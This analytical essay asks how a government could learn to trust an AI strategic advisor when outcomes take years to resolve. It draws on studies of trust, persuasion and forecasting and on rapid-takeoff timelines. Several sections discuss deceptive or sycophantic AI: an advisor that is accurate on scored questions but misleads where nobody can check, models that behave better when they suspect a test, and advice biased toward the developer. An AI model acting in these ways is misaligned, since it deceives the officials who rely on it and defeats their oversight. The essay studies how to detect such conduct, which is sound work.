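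Researchers would first check that a rule improves a strategic advisor's scores on resolved questions. But the rule may stop working on harder questions. For example, leaning towards the status quo might fail during a rapid takeoff.

Breaking an argument into parts makes it easier to check. Suppose the advisor opposes the delay for five reasons: the rival will release its system anyway, the rival's system is just as dangerous, the safety team has no good use for the year, the delay would use up public support, and that support will be more valuable later. If the recommendation needs all five claims, and each has an independent 90% chance of being true, there is only a 59% chance that all five are true. An advisor that claims to be 85% sure would then need to explain the difference. The minister can also score one or two of the claims within months. But she can't see a claim that the advisor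 left out, such as that the rival would have agreed to delay as well.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the coherence of the argument behind a single forecast from consistency across related forecasts. An advisor could argue coherently for a 40% probability and still give an inconsistent probability on a related question, so checking the argument does not check whether the probabilities are consistent.

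In a *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, who may know less than either. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone can recognise it once one system points it out. A debate can reveal hidden assumptions and weak evidence. It does little to expose a mistake that both systems share, since neither has any reason to mention it. The judge may also reward the better speaker.

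Results on forecasting questions fit this worry. According to the same survey, discussion made forecasts more accurate when the models were different, but not when they were copies of one model. Giving each model its own part of the evidence also helped, because the models then revised their views for good reasons and didn't just follow each other. The study of mixed groups didn't measure whether the models' errors differed, so it isn't certain why variety helped. The result is still a good reason to hold debates between systems from different companies.

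Expert grading is the most familiar check, and its hardest part is knowing how much the experts miss. Suppose two experts read the same policy paper separately. One finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second expert found half of the flaws the first one found, so she probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 20. Together the experts found 16, so about four remain. But this assumes the experts search independently. If they trained at the same university and overlook the same things, their lists will overlap more, and the estimate of what remains will be too low.

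Finally, researchers could look inside the model. Shulman imagined computer scientists on the left and the right each doing this with a model trained to predict accurately. They would look for its internal representation of what is really happening and read the answer from that. This is appealing because the representation developed by helping the model predict, not because someone liked the answer.

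A method that Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022 applies a consistency check to the model's internal activity. It looks for a signal that assigns a statement and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%, as a belief should. Other signals could also fit this description, such as whether most people would say the statement is true. Even a perfect reading would reveal only what the model believes, which would help to catch an advisor that deliberately deceives but not one that is sincerely wrong about the delay.

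### Judging the decision process

Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that people often ask the wrong question about AI advice. Researchers who study trust usually ask whether people rely on an AI system when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. That question only makes sense if someone can say what the right answer was. In Benk and Sokol's example, a hiker in fog asks an AI tool which of two paths to take, and it correctly recommends the shorter one. The path has no shelter, and the hiker slips in a storm and injures their head. The tool's accuracy about distance doesn't settle whether taking its advice was a good decision.

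Decisions can be divided into *small-world* ones, where the options and possible results are known, and *large-world* ones, where some of them are unknown or unknowable. One proposal for large-world decisions is to judge the process at several levels. The first level is the choice between the options. The next is the strategy for choosing, such as following a rule, delegating or moving in small steps. The top level is the structure of the decision, meaning which goals and options people consider at all.

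A choice between delaying for a year and not delaying may be a poor way to frame the minister's decision. A good advisor might suggest a three-month delay that she can renew, or a release to a few hundred supervised users. Either would give her some evidence before she had to commit. She can check today whether the advisor raised such options, asked what she wanted to achieve, and said what would change its recommendation.

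Benk and Sokol acknowledge that people will resist judging decisions this way, since calling the hike a success after a head injury sounds absurd. Others think trust research just needs better mathematics, with clearly stated goals and probabilities, but Benk and Sokol reply that such mathematics works only once someone has settled what the problem is. They seem right about what a bare recommendation lacks. But their paper is conceptual, with no experiment, and doesn't show that a better process leads to better results often enough to matter. An advisor could also learn to list options and ask about goals without becoming any wiser.

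A government could use short-range forecasts to test whether graders can recognize reasoning that leads to accurate predictions. The graders would mark the reasoning behind several hundred forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, and the government would later compare the marks with the forecasts' Brier scores. If the well-marked forecasts turned out no more accurate than the rest, the graders' approval of a ten-year strategy would give the government very little reason to trust it.

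## Trust and good behaviour where no one can check

Ministers and the people who grade advisors for them can trust an AI advisor far more or far less than the evidence warrants. This is especially likely when they don't learn whether past advice was right, as is usual in strategy.

### Following an advisor that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people form trust in an advisor. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. One was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor by text message, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

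The researchers told the advisor which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how often participants then switched to the advisor's answer, for each record in the first four.

| Experiment and advisor | Told the right answers? | Final question | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
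|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | One they were unsure of | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | One they were unsure of | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | Yes | One they were sure of, and right about | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | No | One they were sure of, and right about | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | One they were sure of | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4: Another person | Yes | One they were sure of | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

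Participants relied much more on an advisor with a good record if they learned the right answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, the record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random, so differences between the students are unlikely to explain this. Without feedback, nearly half of the students whose advisor had been wrong four times in a row let it talk them out of a correct answer they had given with about 95% confidence.

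Students without feedback sometimes recognised bad arguments. In the first four conversations of that experiment, they accepted 81% of the true answers they had initially disagreed with, but only 48% of the false ones. But they didn't come to distrust the advisor. In the first experiment, students who knew the advisor had been wrong every time rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, and 61% of them still took its advice on the last question. A minister could likewise recognise several weak arguments and still rely on the same advisor the next day.

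Trust in the AI advisors also started high. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with in its first conversation, before it had any track record, while human advisors persuaded 50%. After four right answers, GPT-5 persuaded 90%, which wasn't clearly an improvement. Jones and colleagues concluded that people mostly begin by trusting AI advisors and lose that trust only if they learn of mistakes. A strategic advisor whose mistakes stay hidden for years would therefore keep people's trust.

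In the third experiment, 42% of students who had a conversation with the advisor switched, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message stating its answer. The effect of a good record wasn't clearly larger in conversation, so talking to the advisor made it more convincing without clearly helping students judge it.

The participants were mostly students with no reward for being right, and the advisor was instructed to argue for its assigned answer. A minister would have more at stake, and staff to help her. Students who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade about it. It would therefore be unwise to assume that senior officials are immune, especially since advice about a treaty is much harder to check than an answer to a physics problem.

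### Trust after visible errors

People don't always adjust their trust even when they get feedback. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI answers in grammar, travel-planning and picture-question tasks. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI was right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases, their estimate didn't change.

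Biswas and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove people failed to learn, because they may have rounded their answers or changed their minds only slightly. A small change can also be the correct response. If someone thinks an advisor is right 70% of the time and gives that belief the weight of ten earlier observations, one more right answer should raise the figure to 8/11, or about 73%, and one wrong answer should lower it to 7/11, or about 64%. With only a handful of resolved policy decisions, a minister's trust should therefore stay close to where it started, so those decisions won't correct trust that was too high to begin with.

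Visible errors may also lower trust in a human advisor without raising trust in the AI that catches them. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, gave 157 people a simulated session with a human course advisor. In some sessions the advisor missed an invalid course choice, and in some of those an AI assistant caught the mistake. Everyone ended up with a valid timetable. People trusted the advisor less after a mistake, but seeing the AI catch it didn't detectably raise their trust in the AI. If a ministry uses AI to check its officials' work, ministers may lose faith in the officials and learn little about the AI. But the study tested only a single low-stakes session, so trust in the AI might grow over many corrections.

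De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that longer studies are rare. One exception de Jong cites is a field study in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI planning system over time even though they recognised its flaws. Their trust may well be sensible, because people in logistics soon see whether a plan worked. De Jong also discusses prompts that make people think for themselves before accepting AI advice. These reduce overreliance in short experiments, but people may start to dismiss them automatically, as they do with repeated security warnings.

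### Persuasion without accuracy

AI systems are now more persuasive than some of the best human debaters, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

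The advantage also held when people were giving away real money. They had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to AI raised it by about 21 pence.

AI seems to be more persuasive than human debaters mainly because it says more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had been practising against it. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People also couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether people felt their partner had lied or invented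 things.

A minister who finds her AI advisor convincing has learned very little about whether it is right. She could ask it for one page with a few claims that her staff have time to check. That would remove most of the advantage AI gets from producing so much text, though an AI system as persuasive as a champion debater could still mislead her.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about public opinion, where people have time to reconsider. It would be less reassuring for a decision made soon after the advice, such as a minister signing a treaty the day after talking to her AI advisor.

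### Good records that institutions ignore

People can also trust an advisor too little. Few intelligence agencies have followed Canada in scoring their forecasts, although the Canadian analysts scored very well. Downing Street set up a forecasting operation and later disbanded it. One reason may be that a published record can embarrass senior people.

In the Forethought essay, Finnveden suggested another reason: forecasting methods are useful, but not useful enough for someone using them to easily outcompete experienced professionals in their own field, and professions are slow to change their habits. He expected AI forecasting to spread more easily because people already measure AI with numbers, and because AI will have many other advantages over human experts.

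A minister may also feel that an advisor's average score is a poor guide to the one decision in front of her, and she would be partly right. Suppose the advisor got 92% of 200 scored calls right, with 171 of 180 correct on routine questions but only 13 of 20 on unusual ones. If the one-year delay resembles the unusual questions, the relevant figure is 65% rather than 92%, and with only 20 calls the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

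But she would be wrong to ignore a relevant record just because she decides only once. If she had good evidence that the advisor was right 70% of the time on decisions like this one, and her officials 60%, following the advisor would cut her chance of a mistake from 40% to 30%. That reduction is useful even for a single decision, and more so when the decision is important. She should ask how similar the scored questions are to hers, both for the advisor and for her officials, who may have no scored record.

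### Trust lock-in

Too much trust in one advisor and too little in another can both last a long time. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* calls this *trust lock-in*. People adopt tools they trust, and wide use makes a tool more trusted. This is usually harmless, but if an early tool doesn't deserve its trust, people may keep using it after better ones appear. Its developer also has a commercial reason to make it praise itself and criticise its rivals. Someone with a political agenda could build a tool that looks neutral but steers its users.

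An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose 80% of government offices use advisor A and 20% use a better one, advisor B. Each year, every office asks its current advisor which one to use next year, and each advisor recommends itself 95% of the time. After five years, A still has about 68% of the offices. Its share moves closer to 50% each year but never falls below it, because the recommendations don't depend on which advisor is better. If the offices instead asked an independent evaluator that picked the better advisor 70% of the time, A's share would fall to 30% in the first year.

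A bad strategic advisor may never visibly disappoint its users, whereas a bad product in most markets eventually does. Experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people will keep trusting such an advisor.

The article proposes tools whose workings outsiders can inspect, which would give people evidence for settling disputes over which tools deserve trust. Building the best tools may take more computing power than public-interest groups can afford, but testing other people's tools is cheaper. The article argues that holding back early tools probably wouldn't help, since some tool will come first anyway.

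Finnveden argued that people may be more willing to support a powerful new way of finding the truth before they know what it will conclude, because they expect it to agree with them. A government and its opposition could therefore agree now on how to test and replace an official AI advisor. Once the advisor has advised for or against delaying AI systems, one side will have a reason to protect it and the other a reason to remove it.

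### Answers that please

A minister who trusts her AI advisor exactly as far as its record justifies may still be misled, because the record comes from questions that someone could check. The advisor may behave differently on questions that nobody can check. This could be because its training taught it to please people, its developer has an interest in the answer, or it is deceiving people on purpose.

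For a ten-year strategy, developers have no right answers to train an AI on, so they depend on people's opinions of its advice, and people may prefer what sounds convincing. Forethought raises the same worry about conceptual research, where people are bad at telling correct explanations from merely satisfying ones.

Suppose officials compare two pieces of advice during training. In one, the model says that a delay has a 55% chance of helping and that nobody may ever find out whether it did. In the other, it confidently supports what the officials were already planning. If they choose the confident advice even 60% of the time, training will push the model towards advice like it. Training would penalise a flattering mistake about next month's events once the outcome was known, but it would never penalise one about the next decade.

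AI researchers call the tendency to tell people what they want to hear *sycophancy*. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term reactions.

Jones and colleagues found that AI advisors that flattered people in their opening message had about 2.5 times the odds of persuading them. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the persuasion. Flattery may also be easier to fix than misleading statements. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, down from 40% for GPT-4.5. But when GPT-5 had to argue for a false answer, it made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5.

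The minister can check for sycophancy without waiting for any outcome. Her staff can describe the one-year delay to the advisor in two separate conversations, once as supporters and once as opponents. If the recommendation changes to match the opinion of whoever is asking, it is worth very little. Finnveden wanted independent evaluators to publish how often AI systems contradict themselves when they talk to different audiences. Comparing the two answers won't reveal an error that pleases both sides, such as exaggerating how much the government can control.

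### The developer's interests

Shulman's example of a chatbot that advises a government on how to regulate the chatbot's maker is a different problem, because the advice could be biased even if the bias wouldn't please anyone asking for it. The developer wouldn't need to order the bias. According to Forethought, the builder's incentives can influence a tool through thousands of small design decisions. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a dispute have equally good AI, the company that supplies it can tilt the result by choosing which positions its models will argue for.

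An advisor's record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of whether it has this bias. The company gains nothing from a wrong forecast of a Kenyan election, so an advisor could answer thousands of such questions very well and still give biased advice on AI regulation.

Finnveden suggested looking for it by comparing an AI system's behaviour on questions that differ only in whether they matter to its developer. Evaluators would check whether the system becomes more evasive, changes its tone or relies on different sources. For example, they could write 200 descriptions of powerful AI systems that might need a delay, naming the advisor's own developer as the maker in a random half and a rival in the rest. Suppose the advisor opposes the delay in 80% of the cases about its own developer and 55% of the cases about the rival. That gap is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely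 to be chance. Evaluators could run the test in an afternoon.

However, the test can't detect a bias in favour of the whole industry. If light regulation benefits every AI company, the advisor may oppose delays for its developer's systems and its rivals' equally often. Evaluators could add cases about other industries, such as a new drug or reactor design, but different advice in those cases might be justified because the risks differ from those of an AI system. The developer could also train the advisor to pass the test. Outsiders could make this harder by writing new cases each time and keeping them secret until the test.

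### Deliberate deception

An AI system might also have goals of its own and mislead people to pursue them, and Forethought warns that it could do so specifically when people can't check its answers. This is the hardest cause to test for, because a deceptive advisor has a strong incentive to be accurate on the questions that people score. If an honest advisor and a deceptive one would both get 90% of checkable questions right, a record of 1,000 such questions doesn't change the odds that the minister's advisor is honest.

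In 2025, several research groups reported that leading AI models could often tell a test from ordinary use. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they suspected a test. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, found that models were less likely to misbehave covertly when they believed they were being tested. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how a model will behave in ordinary use.

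A strategic advisor wouldn't need to be good at spotting tests, because it's usually obvious from the question whether people can check the answer. They can check the answer to "Will the company release its model before March?" but not to "Should the government delay?"

To test how an advisor behaves when it thinks no one can check, evaluators need questions that look uncheckable but to which they secretly know the answer. A government has some of these, such as what a rival's negotiators privately admitted years later, or the unpublished results of its own policy trials. But a few deliberate lies are hard to find among honest mistakes. If a deceptive advisor misleads on 1% of such questions and evaluators ask 500, they should expect about five misleading answers. Even an honest advisor with a 10% error rate would get about 50 wrong, give or take seven, so five more wouldn't stand out.

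Testing would work better if it concentrated on subjects where a deceptive system would have the most to gain, such as limits on AI. A system that misled on 30 of 100 such questions would get about 37 wrong, compared with about ten for an honest advisor. It would be hard to find 100 such questions with secret answers, though unpublished safety test results might supply some.

People who notice that advice is bad may still misjudge why. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, the researchers instructed an advisor to mislead participants. Participants whose advisor was always wrong rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. A minister who notices a run of bad advice about AI might likewise take it for honest error and just ask the developer for a more accurate version.

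### Testing people with a misleading advisor

Finnveden's proposed experiment with a deliberately misleading advisor would directly measure how well people notice deception. If people missed it on questions about the next one to twelve months, he thought they should expect to miss it on longer-range questions too, and probably on short-range forecasts in rare, high-stakes situations that an AI could recognise. A deceptive advisor could build a perfect record on monthly forecasts, then use the trust it had earned to mislead people on a single important decision.

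The study could randomly assign people to an honest advisor, a misleading one or none. Participants would give a forecast before and after the advice and say whether they suspected the advisor. Researchers would have the answers about suspicion the same day and the Brier scores within a year. The honest-advisor group matters because people might suspect every advisor. If 40% of people suspected the misleading advisor and 35% suspected the honest one, suspicion would be nearly useless as a warning.

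Researchers have already tested parts of this. In Jones and colleagues' no-feedback experiments, people mostly did not resist an advisor that was always wrong, but the advisor argued openly for one answer, and the questions were about science and logic. Jones and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, in which AI changed people's beliefs about forecasting questions, and a 2024 study by Benton and colleagues on AI that sabotages business decisions. A full test would combine real forecasts, months of waiting and an advisor that hides what it is doing.

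A bad result would be more informative than a good one. If people missed the deception, the minister would know not to count on her staff to catch it. If they caught it, she would know only that they could catch what that team had built, and a more capable AI system might hide deception much better.

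## Whether enough evidence could arrive during a rapid takeoff

An experiment that tests people with a misleading advisor could take a year to score, and a rapid takeoff might be over by then. Nobody knows how long a takeoff would last, so it is useful to work out what a government could learn about its AI advisor in six months, two years or ten years.

### Waiting times in three takeoffs

Suppose one kind of evidence yields *m* results a month, and each result arrives *d* months after the advice. If the government starts collecting on the day a takeoff begins, a takeoff of *T* months gives it

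$$m\times(T-d)$$

results, or none if *d* is longer than *T*. The table applies this to the main kinds of evidence. The nine-month delay comes from the Kenyan business trial and the eighteen-month delay from the Californian job-training estimate. The assumed 100 forecasts a month is somewhat more than Metaculus scored in spring 2026. Five trials a month is roughly the rate at which new papers became available for Vivalt's test of GPT-6 Astra.

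| Evidence | Time to first result | Results a month | Six months | Two years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations and checks that need no outcome | Days | 1,000 (assumed) | 6,000 | 24,000 | 120,000 |
| Backtests on independent large events | Days | Limited by history | About 30 (assumed) | About 30 | About 30, plus a few new ones |
| Forecasts one month ahead | 1 month | 100 (assumed) | 500 | 2,300 | 11,900 |
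| Predictions of trial results | 1 month (assumed) | 5 (assumed) | 25 | 115 | 595 |
| Randomised trials of the advisor | 9 months | 1 (assumed) | 0 | 15 | 111 |
| Forecasts one year ahead | 12 months | 100 (assumed) | 0 | 1,200 | 10,800 |
| Long-run effects estimated from early results | 18 months | 1 (assumed) | 0 | 6 | 102 |
| Major policy calls | 3 years (assumed) | 10 a year (assumed) | 0 | 0 | 70 |

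Six months is long enough to check an advisor for inconsistency and obvious bias, and to score 500 short-term forecasts. If those forecasts were independent, they would probably be enough to distinguish an advisor that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time. But they would all come from the same unusual six months, and skill at forecasting one month ahead may be weak evidence of skill at forecasting years ahead.

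A two-year takeoff adds year-ahead forecasts and about 15 trials in which institutions use the advisor. That would be a decent basis for letting it help run job centres, but the minister still wouldn't have a single scored policy call. Ten years would give her only 70 such calls, which on average would move her from even odds to about 4.5 to 1 that the advisor is right 70% of the time rather than 60%. A policy like Moving to Opportunity, which took twenty years to judge, would produce no scored calls in any of the three cases.

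### How soon a takeoff could start

The AI companies' own plans imply very little time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, which according to Fortune (2026) would be able to set its own research questions. OpenAI says it already has an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days. People still choose what to work on, though, and over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a chance of over 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement, in an essay quoted by akiranin, in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*

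The strongest outside evidence so far came in November 2026 from METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator that spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's confidential data. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speed-up. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months.

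Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) covers the report's serious caveats. METR had little confidence in its conclusion about bottlenecks. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so the public has to take much of the analysis on trust. The index also measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate real improvement. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without people, less than a year away. That is possible, but the estimate's interval is too wide to support much extrapolation.

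A doubling of speed doesn't show that progress will keep getting faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when AI progress would go on accelerating without any more researchers or computing power. Better algorithms affect the pace of further discoveries directly, usually by using up the easy ones. They also produce more capable AI, which can help with the research. Let *A* be the efficiency of the algorithms, *Ȧ* the pace at which it improves, and *C* the capabilities of the AI. Progress in algorithms sustains its own acceleration if

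$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

Each ε is an *elasticity*. For example, ε with the subscripts *C* and *A* is the percentage by which capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. With invented values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, the total is 0.7, and the growth rate falls over time. If AI became twice as useful in research, the 0.5 would become 1 and the total would be 1.1, so growth would keep speeding up.

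The paper's rough calibration puts the threshold at a 15% gain in research productivity for each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising. Two of them called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Lossy self-improvement*, from the newsletter Interconnects, is more skeptical and predicts that friction will make progress look more linear than exponential.

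The experts surveyed in spring 2026 for Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expect much slower progress. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier, and the superforecasters' median is 2047. The definition is demanding, since the AI must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. But these experts have been too cautious about the near future. They expected the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

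All these views are about when AI will reach some level, and a takeoff that starts in 2050 could still last only six months. But a late start would give the government time to build a record beforehand. If it starts recording ten major calls a year in January 2027, it will have about 200 scored calls by 2050 (the median expert's date), 90 by 2039 and none by March 2028 (OpenAI's date). The minister needs about 139 on average, so of these dates only 2050 would give her enough. The advisor would be replaced many times before then, so the record would have to belong to a procedure or an organisation.

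### Whether acceleration shortens the wait

More would happen each year during a takeoff, so more forecasts would resolve. Questions about new AI models, cyberattacks and company revenues might produce several times as many results a month. AI could also speed up some parts of research. In a trial like the Kenyan one, an AI system might do the analysis and writing in a day, but it couldn't shorten the two months needed to observe how much the owners' customers spend.

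Let *h* be the part of a delay that runs at human speed, *f* the part that can speed up, and *s* how many times faster it goes. The new delay is

$$h+\frac{f}{s}$$

Suppose it takes 36 months to judge a policy, with 24 spent on elections, court cases and budgets and 12 on technical work. If technical work becomes ten times faster, the wait falls to about 25 months. If it becomes instant, the wait is still 24 months, so the first result arrives just as a two-year takeoff ends. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Some policy effects also depend on children growing up, which faster technical work would not speed up.

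Acceleration also makes old evidence less relevant. If AI progress doubles in speed, a policy call made three years ago is six years out of date by the old pace. Suppose, for illustration, that a call loses half its value as evidence for every two years of progress at the old pace. After three years, it would keep 35% of its value at the old pace but only 12.5% at double speed. The minister would then need nearly three times as many calls for the same amount of evidence, and they wouldn't arrive much faster.

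For short-range forecasts, she gets twice as many results, but each becomes outdated twice as quickly, so the number she can still use stays about the same. Some evidence should last longer. How a committee behaves under pressure, for example, probably depends more on people than on technology, at least until AI systems do most of the committee's work.

The advice also might not improve as fast as AI in general. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from "broad" ones that matter across the economy, and say that the narrow ones could accelerate alone. The effects on society might then be smaller. But the minister could still face hard decisions about a system that is superb at cyberattacks or AI research, when the advisor's political judgement had hardly changed.

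### How much warrant a decision needs

So far the minister has been looking for strong evidence that her advisor is good. A particular decision may need much less than that, or much more. Let *p* be the chance that the advice is right, *G* the gain from following it if it is right, and *L* the loss if it is wrong, both measured against the best alternative. Following the advice gains *pG* and loses (1 − *p*)*L* on average, so she should follow it when

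$$p>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

Suppose the advisor recommends a three-month delay, which the decision-maker can end or renew. If the advice is right, testers have time to fix a serious flaw, worth 10 units. If it is wrong, the country loses three months of benefits, worth 2 units. She should follow the advice if it has more than a 17% chance of being right, and an advisor could meet that standard without much of a record.

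Now suppose the advisor recommends publishing the system's weights, so that anyone can run it. Being right is again worth 10 units, but being wrong loses 990 because nobody can recall the copies, so the threshold is 99%. No track record could raise *p* that high unless the advisor really were right at least 99% of the time. If its accuracy were 70%, more scored calls would make her surer of that figure, but even certainty would leave *p* at 70%.

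*p* would be lower, because the advice only matters when it differs from what she would have done without it. If the advisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and her officials on 60%, and their errors are independent, the advisor is right in only 0.28/(0.28 + 0.18), or 61%, of their disagreements. She could then accept a possible loss of at most about 1.6 times the possible gain.

Possible dishonesty also limits *p*. If there is a 5% chance that the advisor would deliberately mislead her on a decision like this one, *p* can't exceed 95%, however competent the advisor is. Thousands of accurate forecasts about other subjects would hardly change that 5%.

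Refusing can also be irreversible. If a rival will gain a lasting lead unless she publishes, the gain from being right might be 810 units instead of 10, which would lower the threshold to 55%. A rapid takeoff would probably bring more decisions of this kind, in which every option permanently rules out something important and moderate evidence could be enough to justify a choice. The advisor could exploit this by exaggerating the rival's lead, so her office should write down its own estimates of *G* and *L* before it hears the recommendation.

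The formula can also show that a government is being too cautious. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman said that some countries haggled over the price of COVID-19 vaccines and lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. Spending an extra dollar would have gained them $9 or $99 if the advice to spend it was right, and lost them $1 if it was wrong. The threshold is therefore a 10% or 1% chance that the advice is right, so an unproven advisor would have been good enough. Shulman thought politicians held back partly because they feared the embarrassment of paying for a vaccine that didn't work, and that citing trusted AI advice would protect them from blame. It would protect them equally well when the advice was bad, which is a reason to set the threshold in advance.

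### Relying on it by degrees

A government can rely more on the advisor as evidence comes in. In the first week, staff can ask it for arguments and overlooked options, which they check themselves. After a few months of scored forecasts, they can use its probabilities in decisions that are easy to reverse. After a year or two of trials, it might take over routine choices in the kinds of office where it has been tested. For irreversible decisions, it would remain one source of advice among several, unless the government had no safer option.

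Making decisions more reversible also helps. Giving a few hundred supervised users access to a system risks far less than publishing its weights, so it requires less trust in the advisor. Forethought's *AI for decision advice* argues that in high-stakes cases an AI should point out how important the decision is and ask whether to involve more people, collect more information or consider other options. When given such cases for the article, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often went straight into a detailed analysis, even when they could have recognised that they lacked the context for a useful one.

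The risks of small steps can still add up. If each of twenty "reversible" steps has an independent 2% chance of an irreversible effect, the chance of at least one such effect is about 33%. Competition also pushes governments to move faster than their evidence justifies. Forethought expects that people who rely more on AI advice may be more successful and gain outsized influence, so a cautious government could fall behind a bolder rival.

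A highly trusted advisor's forecasts can also bring about the outcomes they predict, which makes its track record less reliable. Forethought thinks this won't be a serious problem until AI forecasters are very widely trusted, but that is when a government would most want a reliable record.

### People often lack a record too

A fair objection is that this holds AI to a higher standard than human advisors. Ministers already rely on people who have no scored record of major policy calls and have never advised a government through a takeoff.

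The objection is right about the comparison. *G* and *L* already measure the advice against the best alternative. If that alternative is an official's guess, the AI only has to beat the guess, and it would be unreasonable to reject the AI for lacking 139 scored calls when the official has none.

But the minister usually knows other things about a human advisor. She may have watched him work for twenty years, she knows roughly what he wants, and he will probably be much the same next year. She has no comparable knowledge of a model that a company released last month. Human advisors' mistakes are also more varied. If fifty governments each have a different human advisor with an independent 10% chance of making a disastrous mistake, about five governments will make one. If all fifty use the same AI model with the same 10% chance, the average is still five, but there could be a 10% chance that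 all fifty make the mistake at once. For a decision that affects the whole world, the risk of all of them failing together may matter more than average accuracy.

### Could the advisors themselves raise the alarm?

Some writers hope that good AI advice would prevent the worst outcomes of a takeoff. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, imagines advisors that people trust, that deserve the trust, and that share reliable methods for finding the truth. If an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid acceleration once AI can design better AI, is dangerous, these advisors would say so. Each government would know its rivals were hearing the same warning, so it would have less reason to fear that they would race ahead. Goldhaber doesn't assume that the advisors would recommend stopping. He says building them to argue for that conclusion would destroy the trust that makes them useful.

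Goldhaber lists objections to his own idea, including that the advice may be too hard to validate and that trustworthy advisors may take much longer to build than merely clever ones. Both objections are consistent with the waiting times above. He assumes the advisors already deserve trust on strategy, but in a takeoff lasting six months or two years, no policy judgment could be scored in time to show that any of them do.

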